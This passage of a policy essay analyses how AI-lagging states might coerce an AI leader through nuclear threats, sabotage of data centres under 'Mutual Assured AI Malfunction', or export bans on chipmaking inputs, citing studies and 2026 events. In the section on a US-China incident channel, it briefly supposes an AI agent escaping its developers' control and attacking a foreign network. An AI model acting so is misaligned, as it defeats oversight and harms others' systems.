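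The target of a demand also has to give way in public, whereas a government deterred from invading can claim it never meant to. An AI leader that hands over a share of its gains the day before a deadline has plainly yielded to a threat, and other nuclear-armed laggards might then try the same thing.

A demand not to invade has an obvious limit, but a demand for money can grow. A leader that pays this year may face a demand for twice as much next year, and the laggard may have spent the first payment on missiles. The laggard would have to promise not to ask for more, and the leader would have as much reason to doubt that promise as the laggard has to doubt the leader's.

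Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, add that nuclear weapons are bad at taking things, since a warhead can destroy a disputed port but can't seize it as an army might. Destroying the leader's cities would not bring the laggard a share of AI profits either, so the threat works only if the leader believes it and pays. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A country facing conquest may have little left to lose by retaliating, but one denied a share of AI profits would be risking everything it still has.

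### What the record of threats can tell us

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested these ideas on 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. States sometimes made a demand together, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

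| Success rate of threats | Nuclear challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---:|---:|
| All nuclear challengers, against all non-nuclear ones | 20% | 32% |
| Nuclear challengers with non-nuclear targets, against all other pairs | 16% | 33% |
| Model estimate, nuclear against non-nuclear challengers | 29% | 41% |
| Model estimate, the same but only for non-nuclear targets | 24% | 40% |

The model controls for conventional strength, the importance of the issue and other differences, and shows no reliable benefit from nuclear weapons. But it doesn't prove that they make threats less effective. Only ten nuclear challengers succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate from about one in ten to one in three.

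Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined international crises between 1945 and 2000 and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against states without nuclear weapons. Kroenig reports in *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* that in crises between nuclear states, the side with more warheads was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

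These results conflict less than they seem to, because a state can win a crisis without making a threat. Beardsley and Asal took their cases from a database of crises, as did Kroenig, and about 85% of those crises contain no coercive threat, according to Sechser and Fuhrmann. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union. Many studies also count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, but Iraq had rejected the American ultimatum and the United States had to fight. A lagging state that can't win a war against the AI leader needs its threat to succeed without fighting.

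Kroenig defended the database on the blog Duck of Minerva, saying that scholars had long accepted it and that his result survived many checks. But Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that having weapons that could survive an attack mattered more than having the larger arsenal. This would favour a lagging state with a few well-hidden missiles. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions, because the sample is small and the results change with the choice of statistical model.

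Case selection could distort all these findings. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute and weak states demand 30%. If targets accept half of each group's demands, the two groups have the same success rate, but the strong states get three times as much. Nuclear weapons could therefore bring large gains without raising the success rate that Sechser and Fuhrmann measured.

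Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states pick harder disputes, and found that 51% of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. They also modelled the decision to make a threat together with the threat's outcome, and their conclusion held. These checks are useful, but classifying a demand as territorial doesn't show how much territory the challenger wanted.

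A different kind of selection occurs before any crisis begins, because ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Beardsley makes this point against Sechser and Fuhrmann in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, but it also applies to his own study. If nuclear states win more crises, the cause may be the determination that led them to build the weapons.

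In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) find only ten demands for change since 1945 that came with an open or implied threat to use nuclear weapons. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. They argue that when states can see a nuclear threat coming, those that care little about the issue back out early. The states that remain are all committed, so their warhead counts don't predict the winner. The outcome depends on how much resolve each side can show during the crisis. Surprise threats are an exception, because the target hasn't yet taken the challenger's nuclear advantage into account.

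A laggard could not rely on surprise in this way, since it would rarely have the nuclear advantage. It might succeed by showing that it cares more about the outcome than the leader does. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), whom Downes and Glaser cite, argue that states with small arsenals make the more credible threats in nuclear crises. This is partly because less determined weak states give in before a crisis begins, so the finding doesn't mean that every weak state can expect to win.

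These studies each include few cases like the one that matters here, in which a weaker nuclear state threatens a stronger one. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of about 40 failed threats by nuclear states, only four had a target that also had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made three of them against China and India made one against Pakistan, so the challenger was the stronger side each time. The Cuban missile crisis comes a little closer. The Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States, but in exchange for withdrawing its missiles from Cuba, it obtained a promise not to invade the island and the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

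### Fuel and food for North Korea

North Korea has also received aid in return for concessions. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon in exchange for a US promise of 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors. The oil arrived until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. An international consortium began building the reactors but never finished them.

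North Korea then left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, restarted its own reactor and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Four months later it agreed to shut down Yongbyon again and disable it in return for up to a million tons of oil or equivalent aid. It received most of this aid before the deal collapsed. In 2012 the United States offered 240,000 tons of food in return for a halt to nuclear and missile tests, but withdrew the offer after North Korea launched a rocket.

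The timing suggests that the 2006 test helped North Korea get aid. But the other countries in the talks had already offered energy aid in 2005, and much of the food North Korea received was famine relief. China and South Korea also had their own reasons for sending aid, including fear of what would happen if the country collapsed. More recently, North Korea has obtained food and fuel from Russia through ordinary trade, in exchange for shells and soldiers.

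A larger arsenal has not obviously brought larger payments. By the Hanoi summit in 2019, North Korea had tested a much more powerful bomb and missiles that could reach the United States. Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for sanctions relief, and President Trump refused.

The sums were also small. The Congressional Research Service counted about $1.3 billion of American aid to North Korea between 1995 and 2008, or less than $100 million a year. A real share of AI profits could cost a leader far more. North Korea's experience suggests that a lagging state might accept limits on its weapons in exchange for modest payments, especially if the leader can present the deal as arms control. But the lagging state would give up part of its leverage and would need some way to respond if the payments stopped.

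### An auction in risk

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction. The comparison helps explain why the same arsenal can prevent an invasion but fail to secure a payment. A state can bid, for example, by putting its missiles on alert or firing a single warhead at a remote target. It can do this even while losing on the battlefield, because it still has its warheads.

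This makes nuclear threats more believable than they first appear. Schelling called such a move a threat that leaves something to chance. A government need not be willing to commit suicide, only to run some risk of a war that neither side wants. The most risk it should accept is roughly

loss from giving way ÷ loss from nuclear war

In the earlier example, the leader would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 5% (10 ÷ 200). Suppose the laggard is poorer and values the promised share at 30, but a nuclear war would cost it 1,000 because it would cease to exist. It would accept a risk of only up to 3% (30 ÷ 1,000). The leader could therefore accept more risk than the laggard, even though the laggard values the share three times as much.

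If the leader wants to conquer the laggard, the laggard would lose 900 by surrendering, so it would accept a risk of up to 90%. If conquest is worth 50 to the leader, the leader would accept a risk of only up to 25%. Fearon makes a similar judgement about North Korea, where Kim plausibly cares more about staying in power than China, the United States or South Korea cares about removing him. This gives other states a good reason not to invade North Korea, but no reason to pay it.

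Real bidders don't know each other's limits, so a laggard might bluff successfully, or both sides might go too far. Governments may also dislike this kind of bidding. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear challengers made shows of military force in about 78% of cases and other challengers in 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They think leaders prefer to keep control, even when that means accepting defeat.

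### When would a missed payment be worth the risk?

If AI has already made a lagging state richer than it is today, losing payments from the AI leader would disappoint it but would not threaten its security. Its government would struggle to convince anyone that it would risk nuclear war over a higher standard of living.

The money would matter more if the laggard depended on it. If machines did most of the work, few people earned wages, and the leader's payments funded pensions, hospitals and police, a sudden stop could bring down the laggard's government. If that raised the laggard's loss from 30 to 400, it would accept a 40% risk and could easily take more risk than the leader. A share that included sensors or software for protecting its missiles might matter just as much, because losing those tools could later expose the laggard to a disarming strike.

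An existing agreement to share gains could also strengthen the laggard's position. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge that deterrence and compellence are often hard to tell apart, because states disagree about what the legitimate status quo is. Demanding a share that nobody has promised is clearly compellence, but if the leader has paid every year for a decade, warning it not to stop is closer to deterrence, because stopping would change the status quo.

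The agreement makes it easier for the leader to pay without humiliation, because the leader can say it is keeping its word. It also sets the amount, so the leader has less reason to fear a bigger demand next. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that people tend to be more determined when defending the status quo than when trying to change it. The laggard's citizens might see a missed payment as theft, and foreign governments might sympathise with them.

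But once the payments stop, restarting them takes compellence, even if the laggard has a contract. Sechser and Fuhrmann count among failed threats Britain's 1982 demand that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands and the American and British demands in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait. In both cases a nuclear power wanted to restore the situation before an invasion, and the invader refused. Britain and the United States did not threaten to use nuclear weapons, and they had conventional forces that could reverse the invasions. A laggard would probably lack such forces.

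The agreement also doesn't make nuclear war less destructive, so in the example the laggard's limit stays at 3% unless the agreement makes it value the payments more. It would have to value them at more than 50, instead of 30, to outbid the leader. An agreement that transfers power stations or chips outright would help more, because the leader might have to send soldiers to take them back. The laggard could then treat the breach as the start of an invasion.

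### Letting a machine make the threat

A lagging state might try to make its threat believable by taking the launch decision away from people who would hesitate. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) warns that a state could use an automated launch system for coercion. Russia's Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack, whereas a coercive system would launch if another country refused a demand.

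Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he keeps control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack.

| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat |
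|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but the difference could be chance |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

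The first survey included an explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. The second left it out, which made the two versions more alike. In the first survey, people also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely with automation, which could itself make them more willing to back down.

The members of parliament thought nuclear use was equally likely in both versions, but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or had a better excuse for backing down from it. Each member of parliament saw both versions, while each participant from the public saw only one, so the two groups' results aren't directly comparable.

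Even in the first survey, 42–47% of people supported defying the threat. The scenario also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which a real government might not know. And participants were deciding whether to defend an ally against Russia, which has a huge arsenal. The experiment can't show what an AI leader would do if a much weaker state demanded money. Schwartz and Horowitz say that their scenario could count as either deterrence or compellence.

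Enforcing a payment would also be harder to automate. Sensors can detect missiles, with some false alarms, but a late payment may be due to a bank error or a dispute over what the leader owes, rather than a refusal to pay. A machine that launched nuclear weapons over a late payment would be very dangerous. If people could override it, the leader would expect them to do so. The leader might also hack the machine, or attack before the laggard switched it on.

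### Taking the share a little at a time

A leader that wants to avoid a nuclear crisis can reduce the payments gradually. Schelling illustrated this tactic with a child whose parents tell him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth a punishment.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how an AI leader might do this on a larger scale. It could build overwhelming conventional forces and use propaganda to persuade a rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. It could also carry out small, deniable attacks on the rival's industry and research. Each time, the rival would have to choose between accepting a limited loss and risking its existence.

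The leader might also seize something quickly and leave the rival to decide whether to fight for it. *Threading the Needle* (2025) quotes Elbridge Colby, now the American undersecretary of defence for policy, who feared that China could take Taiwan this way. Taiwan's friends might then find it too difficult, costly and risky to take the island back. An AI leader with much better drones and cyber weapons could attempt such seizures more often, including against nuclear-armed states.

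Gradual pressure is still dangerous for the leader, because it may not know how much the laggard will tolerate. Suppose the leader withholds another tenth of the promised share each year, and the laggard's government can survive on half but would fall with less. The first five cuts cause only protests, so the leader expects the same response to the sixth, but the laggard responds with a nuclear alert. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that a head of government may endure a great deal and then react violently to a minor insult. An AI that could predict or manipulate such decisions would reduce this risk. According to the essay, superhuman persuasion would probably work well on people without help, but their own AI advisers could protect them.

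If the laggard announced exactly how far payments could fall before it retaliated, the leader would know it could safely cut them to that level. Keeping the limit vague might deter some of the early cuts, but it would raise the risk of war by mistake. The laggard has no nuclear response small enough to use when the leader cuts a payment by a tenth. A nuclear alert would frighten the laggard's own citizens and might start a war, while the laggard could withhold a tenth of its exports without risking either.

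## Can laggards deter an AI leader by threatening to sabotage its projects?

A laggard that can't credibly threaten nuclear war over money could threaten the leader's AI instead. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have destroyed both.

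MAIM's proponents argue that a rival's superintelligence project endangers a state whether or not the rival keeps control of it. A rival that keeps control may become strong enough to dominate everyone else, and one that loses control may endanger everyone, including itself. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that assurances would not help. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example.

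Laggards worry most about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. If a recursion made the leader's research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace.

The proposed responses form an escalation ladder. A worried state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the leader a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that attacks on AI projects are feasible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and most AI companies have lax security.

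"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts that this standoff will arise without a treaty but argues that states must work to keep it stable. It recommends that they tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and allowing inspections, so that nobody mistakes a consumer chatbot service for a bid for dominance. It advises states against protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals panic.

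### Preventing an outcome instead of punishing it

Unlike nuclear retaliation, which deters by punishment, MAIM would deter by denial, because a state would destroy or delay the dangerous project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They also point out that sabotage can deter even if the leader never learns who was responsible, because the leader loses the project anyway. But a laggard that wants concessions has to reveal itself, since the leader can't make them to an anonymous saboteur.

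Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, think the nuclear analogy is backwards. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stand ready to do so. He and two colleagues warned earlier that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". A side that believes the other may be about to attack its data centres has a reason to attack first.

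Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence has worked even when its assumptions did not fully hold, and that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM. They are right that a frightened state might sabotage a rival whether or not the practice had a name. But Mazarr doubts that states are that frightened yet. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay ahead, and Chinese experts, according to most reports, expect a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A public doctrine of sabotage could make both governments more fearful.

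### Would a laggard know when to act?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a missile attack is a distinct event that early-warning systems can detect. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, argues that AI has no comparable line. Companies automate their research gradually, so the leader could reach the point where AI systems do all the research through small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. By then, it may be too late to respond.

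A foreign government must also find out what is happening inside a laboratory, and nothing like the radioactive particles from a nuclear test would reveal the arrival of superintelligence. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes how British and American weather aircraft detected the Soviet Union's first nuclear test by collecting such particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials doubted the evidence.

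AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes several ways spies could misjudge a rival's AI progress. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Progress may also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or take place at many sites at once. And because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too, the spying could increase tension.

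Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the leader is attempting a recursion. Suppose also that the laggard's intelligence service detects 90% of real attempts but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About two-thirds of its alarms would then be false, so a laggard that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that posed no such threat.

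Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, and that in most projections it takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that a red line needn't be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit.

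This answers the objection that MAIM needs an exact threshold, but it does much less to answer the one about observation. If a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, everyone would know that something had happened, even if they disagreed about how to respond. A recursion, however, might look like an ordinary busy data centre from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections, which they expect rivals to accept under the threat of sabotage. But MIRI points out that this is circular, because a laggard needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs a believable threat to obtain inspections.

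MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at their concentration in large data centres. Other states can monitor these much more easily than they can assess a model's abilities. But an early line would also delay useful AI, including any AI the leader had promised to share.

How easily a laggard can monitor the leader also depends on which country leads. According to AI Frontiers, China can watch American companies more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, because American laboratories have weak security and China's government can monitor its own citizens closely. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but if China led, it could stop publishing the most important ones.

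### What if sabotage only delays the leader?

A nuclear warhead that reaches a city will almost certainly destroy much of it, whereas sabotage might delay the leader by only a few months. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the leader could rebuild its data centres or train its models elsewhere. MIRI adds that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges vulnerable to it. In exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

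A delay helps a laggard most when it is close behind. If China were nine months behind and sabotage delayed the United States by six, the gap would shrink to three months. Russia might be five years behind, so a six-month delay would make little difference unless it could sabotage the leader repeatedly. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that states with weak AI programmes might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival or stealing its models.

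Theft is another way to close the gap. A trained model is largely a file of numbers called weights, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal such a file today. A commenter on their article argues that this would count as sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage. Theft would also give the laggard some of the gains without the leader's consent, but the laggard would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

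Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a different difficulty in their earlier critique. The leader loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to the leader, stopping voluntarily is worth 0, and a failed attempt is worth -10 because of wasted investment and damage. The leader should then race unless it thinks sabotage has at least a 91% chance of succeeding.

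Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even against a leader that refused to stop. The leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good argument for using sabotage to slow the leader down, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter the leader.

Giving the leader a better alternative to racing would help more. Suppose the two sides could agree to develop AI slowly together, and the leader valued this at 40. Sabotage would then need only a 55% chance of success to make racing the worse choice. So a laggard with modest means of sabotage should offer something attractive alongside the threat, perhaps limits on its own AI. MIRI recommends studying how threats might work alongside believable promises to share benefits.

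### Data centres under attack in 2026

War in the Gulf has provided some evidence about how long physical damage lasts. In the early hours of 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) leaves open whether Iran aimed at the data centres, while Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* describes them as deliberate targets.

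According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Iranian drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Banking apps and company services in the region failed. But the disruption stayed local because Amazon spreads its services over many sites, and it told customers to move their work to other regions.

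Repairs have taken much longer than the first reports suggested. Two days after the attack, Amazon said recovery in the Emirates was progressing. More than six months later, Hindustan Times reported that damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline and that Amazon had given no completion date. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, which are separate groups of data centres. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that damage to several zones had effectively taken Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline.

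The attacks show that a few cheap drones can put a data centre out of use for at least half a year, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that AI infrastructure is vulnerable. Large AI data centres may be even more exposed, since they are bigger targets and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, according to Hindustan Times. But the attacks also support the critics, because customers who kept copies elsewhere could carry on. A leader with copies of its models in several countries would lose computing power but not the models.

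The sites were also general cloud-computing facilities close to Iran, and the United States and Iran were already at war. China would find it much harder to hit data centres in Virginia or Texas. Mazarr argues that neither China nor the United States could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's supporters can reply that frontier training is concentrated in far fewer places, which is true for now.

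### Could an attack on a data centre turn nuclear?

The leader may in turn try to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile attack on American soil would be even more provocative. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination later rather than nuclear war now.

Under MAIM, states would try to limit this danger by putting data centres in remote places and escalating slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect attitudes to change. They argue that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments might come to tolerate attacks on dangerous AI projects, as they already tolerate a good deal of espionage and hacking.

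These replies work best for milder forms of sabotage. States hack each other constantly without going to war, but hacking may only slow a project. Attacks on many data centres and power stations at once are the most likely to stop it, but also the most likely to start a war. The leader may therefore believe a laggard's threats to hack its projects but doubt that it would launch the larger attacks.

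A laggard's willingness to attack also depends on what it stands to lose. In the earlier example, a laggard would accept up to a 90% risk of nuclear war to avoid conquest but only 3% to secure its promised share. If attacking the leader's data centres carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, the laggard would do it to avoid conquest but not to secure its share.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely the threat would be to work if the United States led and China lagged. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the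 threat would work. The numbers are personal judgements, but even someone who finds each step fairly likely should not count on all three happening.

### When the threat expires

Sabotage can prevent a superintelligent AI only before the leader has finished training it. After that, the leader can copy the weights to many sites, so destroying the original data centre would no longer eliminate the AI. The laggard could still destroy the chips that run the copies. This would reduce how much work the AI could do, perhaps by a great deal, but the leader would not have to develop it again.

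Sabotage is even harder if the leader spreads its AI across many sites. If the laggard has a 70% chance of disabling any site it attacks, it has the same chance of shutting down an AI that runs at only one. If the AI runs at ten sites and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of disabling all ten is below 3%. The leader would have about a 62% chance of keeping three or more, which might be enough to continue its most important work and organise repairs.

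The leader could also use its AI for defence. A system that outpaces humans at finding software flaws could close the routes that covert saboteurs depend on, and better drones and interceptors could protect buildings. Mazarr and his colleagues warned that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack altogether. This gives the laggard a reason to act before then, when its evidence is weakest.

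Mazarr now expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps. If so, the threat of sabotage would weaken gradually. For example, the leader might become very hard to hack several years before it could protect its power lines. The laggard would then lose the least dangerous methods of sabotage first and be left with those most likely to start a war.

The leader can also weaken the threat without any breakthrough. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make that infrastructure more resilient. They mean to reduce the temptation to attack, but following their advice would also take away much of a laggard's leverage.

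Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting everything would take a lot of time and effort, which would make the leader less competitive. They add that a state that fortified its projects while refusing inspections would confirm its hostile intentions. The Gulf attacks have made it harder to infer hostile intentions from such behaviour. Hindustan Times reports that Emirati officials have considered building data centres underground because of Iranian drones, and an AI leader could give the same explanation for its own bunkers. If the leader allowed inspections, they might show what the bunkers contained.

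### Does the new US-China channel help?

MAIM depends on rivals telling each other what they would regard as a bid for dominance. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced regular talks with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next talks were due by November.

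The channel was still unfinished in November. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the United States and China were creating the channel so that each could quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. He also said they intended to share good practice in testing new models before release.

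Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. If an American AI agent escaped its developers' control and attacked a Chinese network, a prompt call might keep China from making the dangerous mistake of thinking the United States had ordered the attack.

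But an incident channel is for reporting something that has already gone wrong. MAIM requires each side to know how far the other's research has advanced before anything goes wrong. An intelligence recursion that went as planned would not count as an incident, though it is the event MAIM is most meant to deter.

The talks could in principle cover red lines, but neither government's announcement mentions inspections or an agreed limit on AI research. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this.

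The arrangement also leaves out every other laggard. Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of catching up. Russia would need its own way to tell the leader what would provoke an attack.

### From stopping a project to sharing its gains

A laggard's threat of sabotage may not last long enough to make the leader keep its promises. While the leader is still training the decisive system, sabotage could deprive it of everything it hopes to gain, so it may promise generous payments to be left alone. But the payments fall due later, when the leader has copies of the system and better defences, and breaking the promise would no longer put the system itself at risk.

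A laggard could still use sabotage to punish the leader. Suppose the leader would lose 30 from a six-month interruption and sees a 42% chance that the laggard would cause one (the product of Delaney's first two estimates). It would then expect to lose about 12.6, more than the 10 it would save by withholding a promised share. But Delaney's estimates are for a China that fears losing nearly all its power. If the laggard had merely missed out on a payment, the leader might put the chance at 10% and expect to lose only 3.

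An attack might also destroy what the laggard wants. The data centres that produce the leader's wealth would probably also produce the laggard's share of it, and a laggard whose hospitals depended on them would suffer at once. The laggard might prefer a short, reversible disruption, which would hurt both sides less, but the leader could then repair the weakness that made it possible.

A laggard should therefore use the threat early, to obtain things that will still be useful after the threat is gone. It might ask for chips or copies of the leader's models instead of future payments. Delaney doubts that anything the United States said or did before gaining a decisive advantage would bind it afterwards. One possible exception he mentions is that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that safeguard.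 He thinks the United States may be reluctant to constrain itself that much. China would also have to verify that the safeguard worked, and the safeguard would protect China's government without guaranteeing it any money.

The leader could also agree to leave its data centres exposed for as long as it owed payments. Moving them underground in secret would be hard, so the laggard might notice a breach in time to respond. But the leader could send copies of its best model to a dozen hidden sites without the laggard knowing.

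## Which supply chains could laggards cut, and how soon would it hurt?

A laggard that makes something the leader's computers need can stop selling it, which is much less dangerous than attacking the leader's data centres. An export ban kills nobody, and a government can lift it in a day or limit it to match a minor breach. The leader should therefore find this threat easier to believe than a nuclear one. But a ban takes time to hurt, and the leader keeps everything it has already bought.

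Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* that many economic networks grow unevenly until a few hubs have most of the connections, so a buyer refused by one seller can't always go to another. They say that a state which controls a hub can use it to gather information about others or to shut them out. For example, banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a company in Belgium. After the attacks of September 2001 the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

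The state needs legal authority over the companies at the hub, as Farrell notes, and institutions that can use it, such as an export-control office that companies obey. Several governments may have authority over the same company. ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines, gets the light sources for them from a subsidiary in California, which helps the United States claim a say in where the machines go. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) reports that China agreed to let shipments resume as part of a trade settlement with the United States.

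### From a design to a finished AI chip

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with design software, often adding circuit designs licensed from other companies. A chip plant then builds the circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and an EUV machine prints one layer of the design using a patterned plate called a photomask. Other machines etch the pattern and add thin films, and the plant repeats these steps for dozens of layers. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to avoid leaving the processor idle. Manufacturers then package the processor and its memory side by side on a thin sheet of silicon wiring.

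Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives shares for the early stages, using industry data from about 2021. Tung's *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) estimates Taiwan's share of the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Yonhap's *Samsung keeps DRAM lead as SK hynix claws back global share* gives July to September 2026 figures for DRAM, the ordinary memory chips that companies use to make HBM. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, describes HBM and packaging.

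| Stage | Who controls it | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States | 96% |
| Licensed circuit designs | United States, Britain | 52%, 43% |
| EUV machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% |
| Machines that coat wafers for printing | Japan | 96% |
| Advanced photomasks | Japan, United States, Taiwan | 53%, 40%, 7% |
| Foundries, for chips of all kinds | Taiwan | Over 78% |
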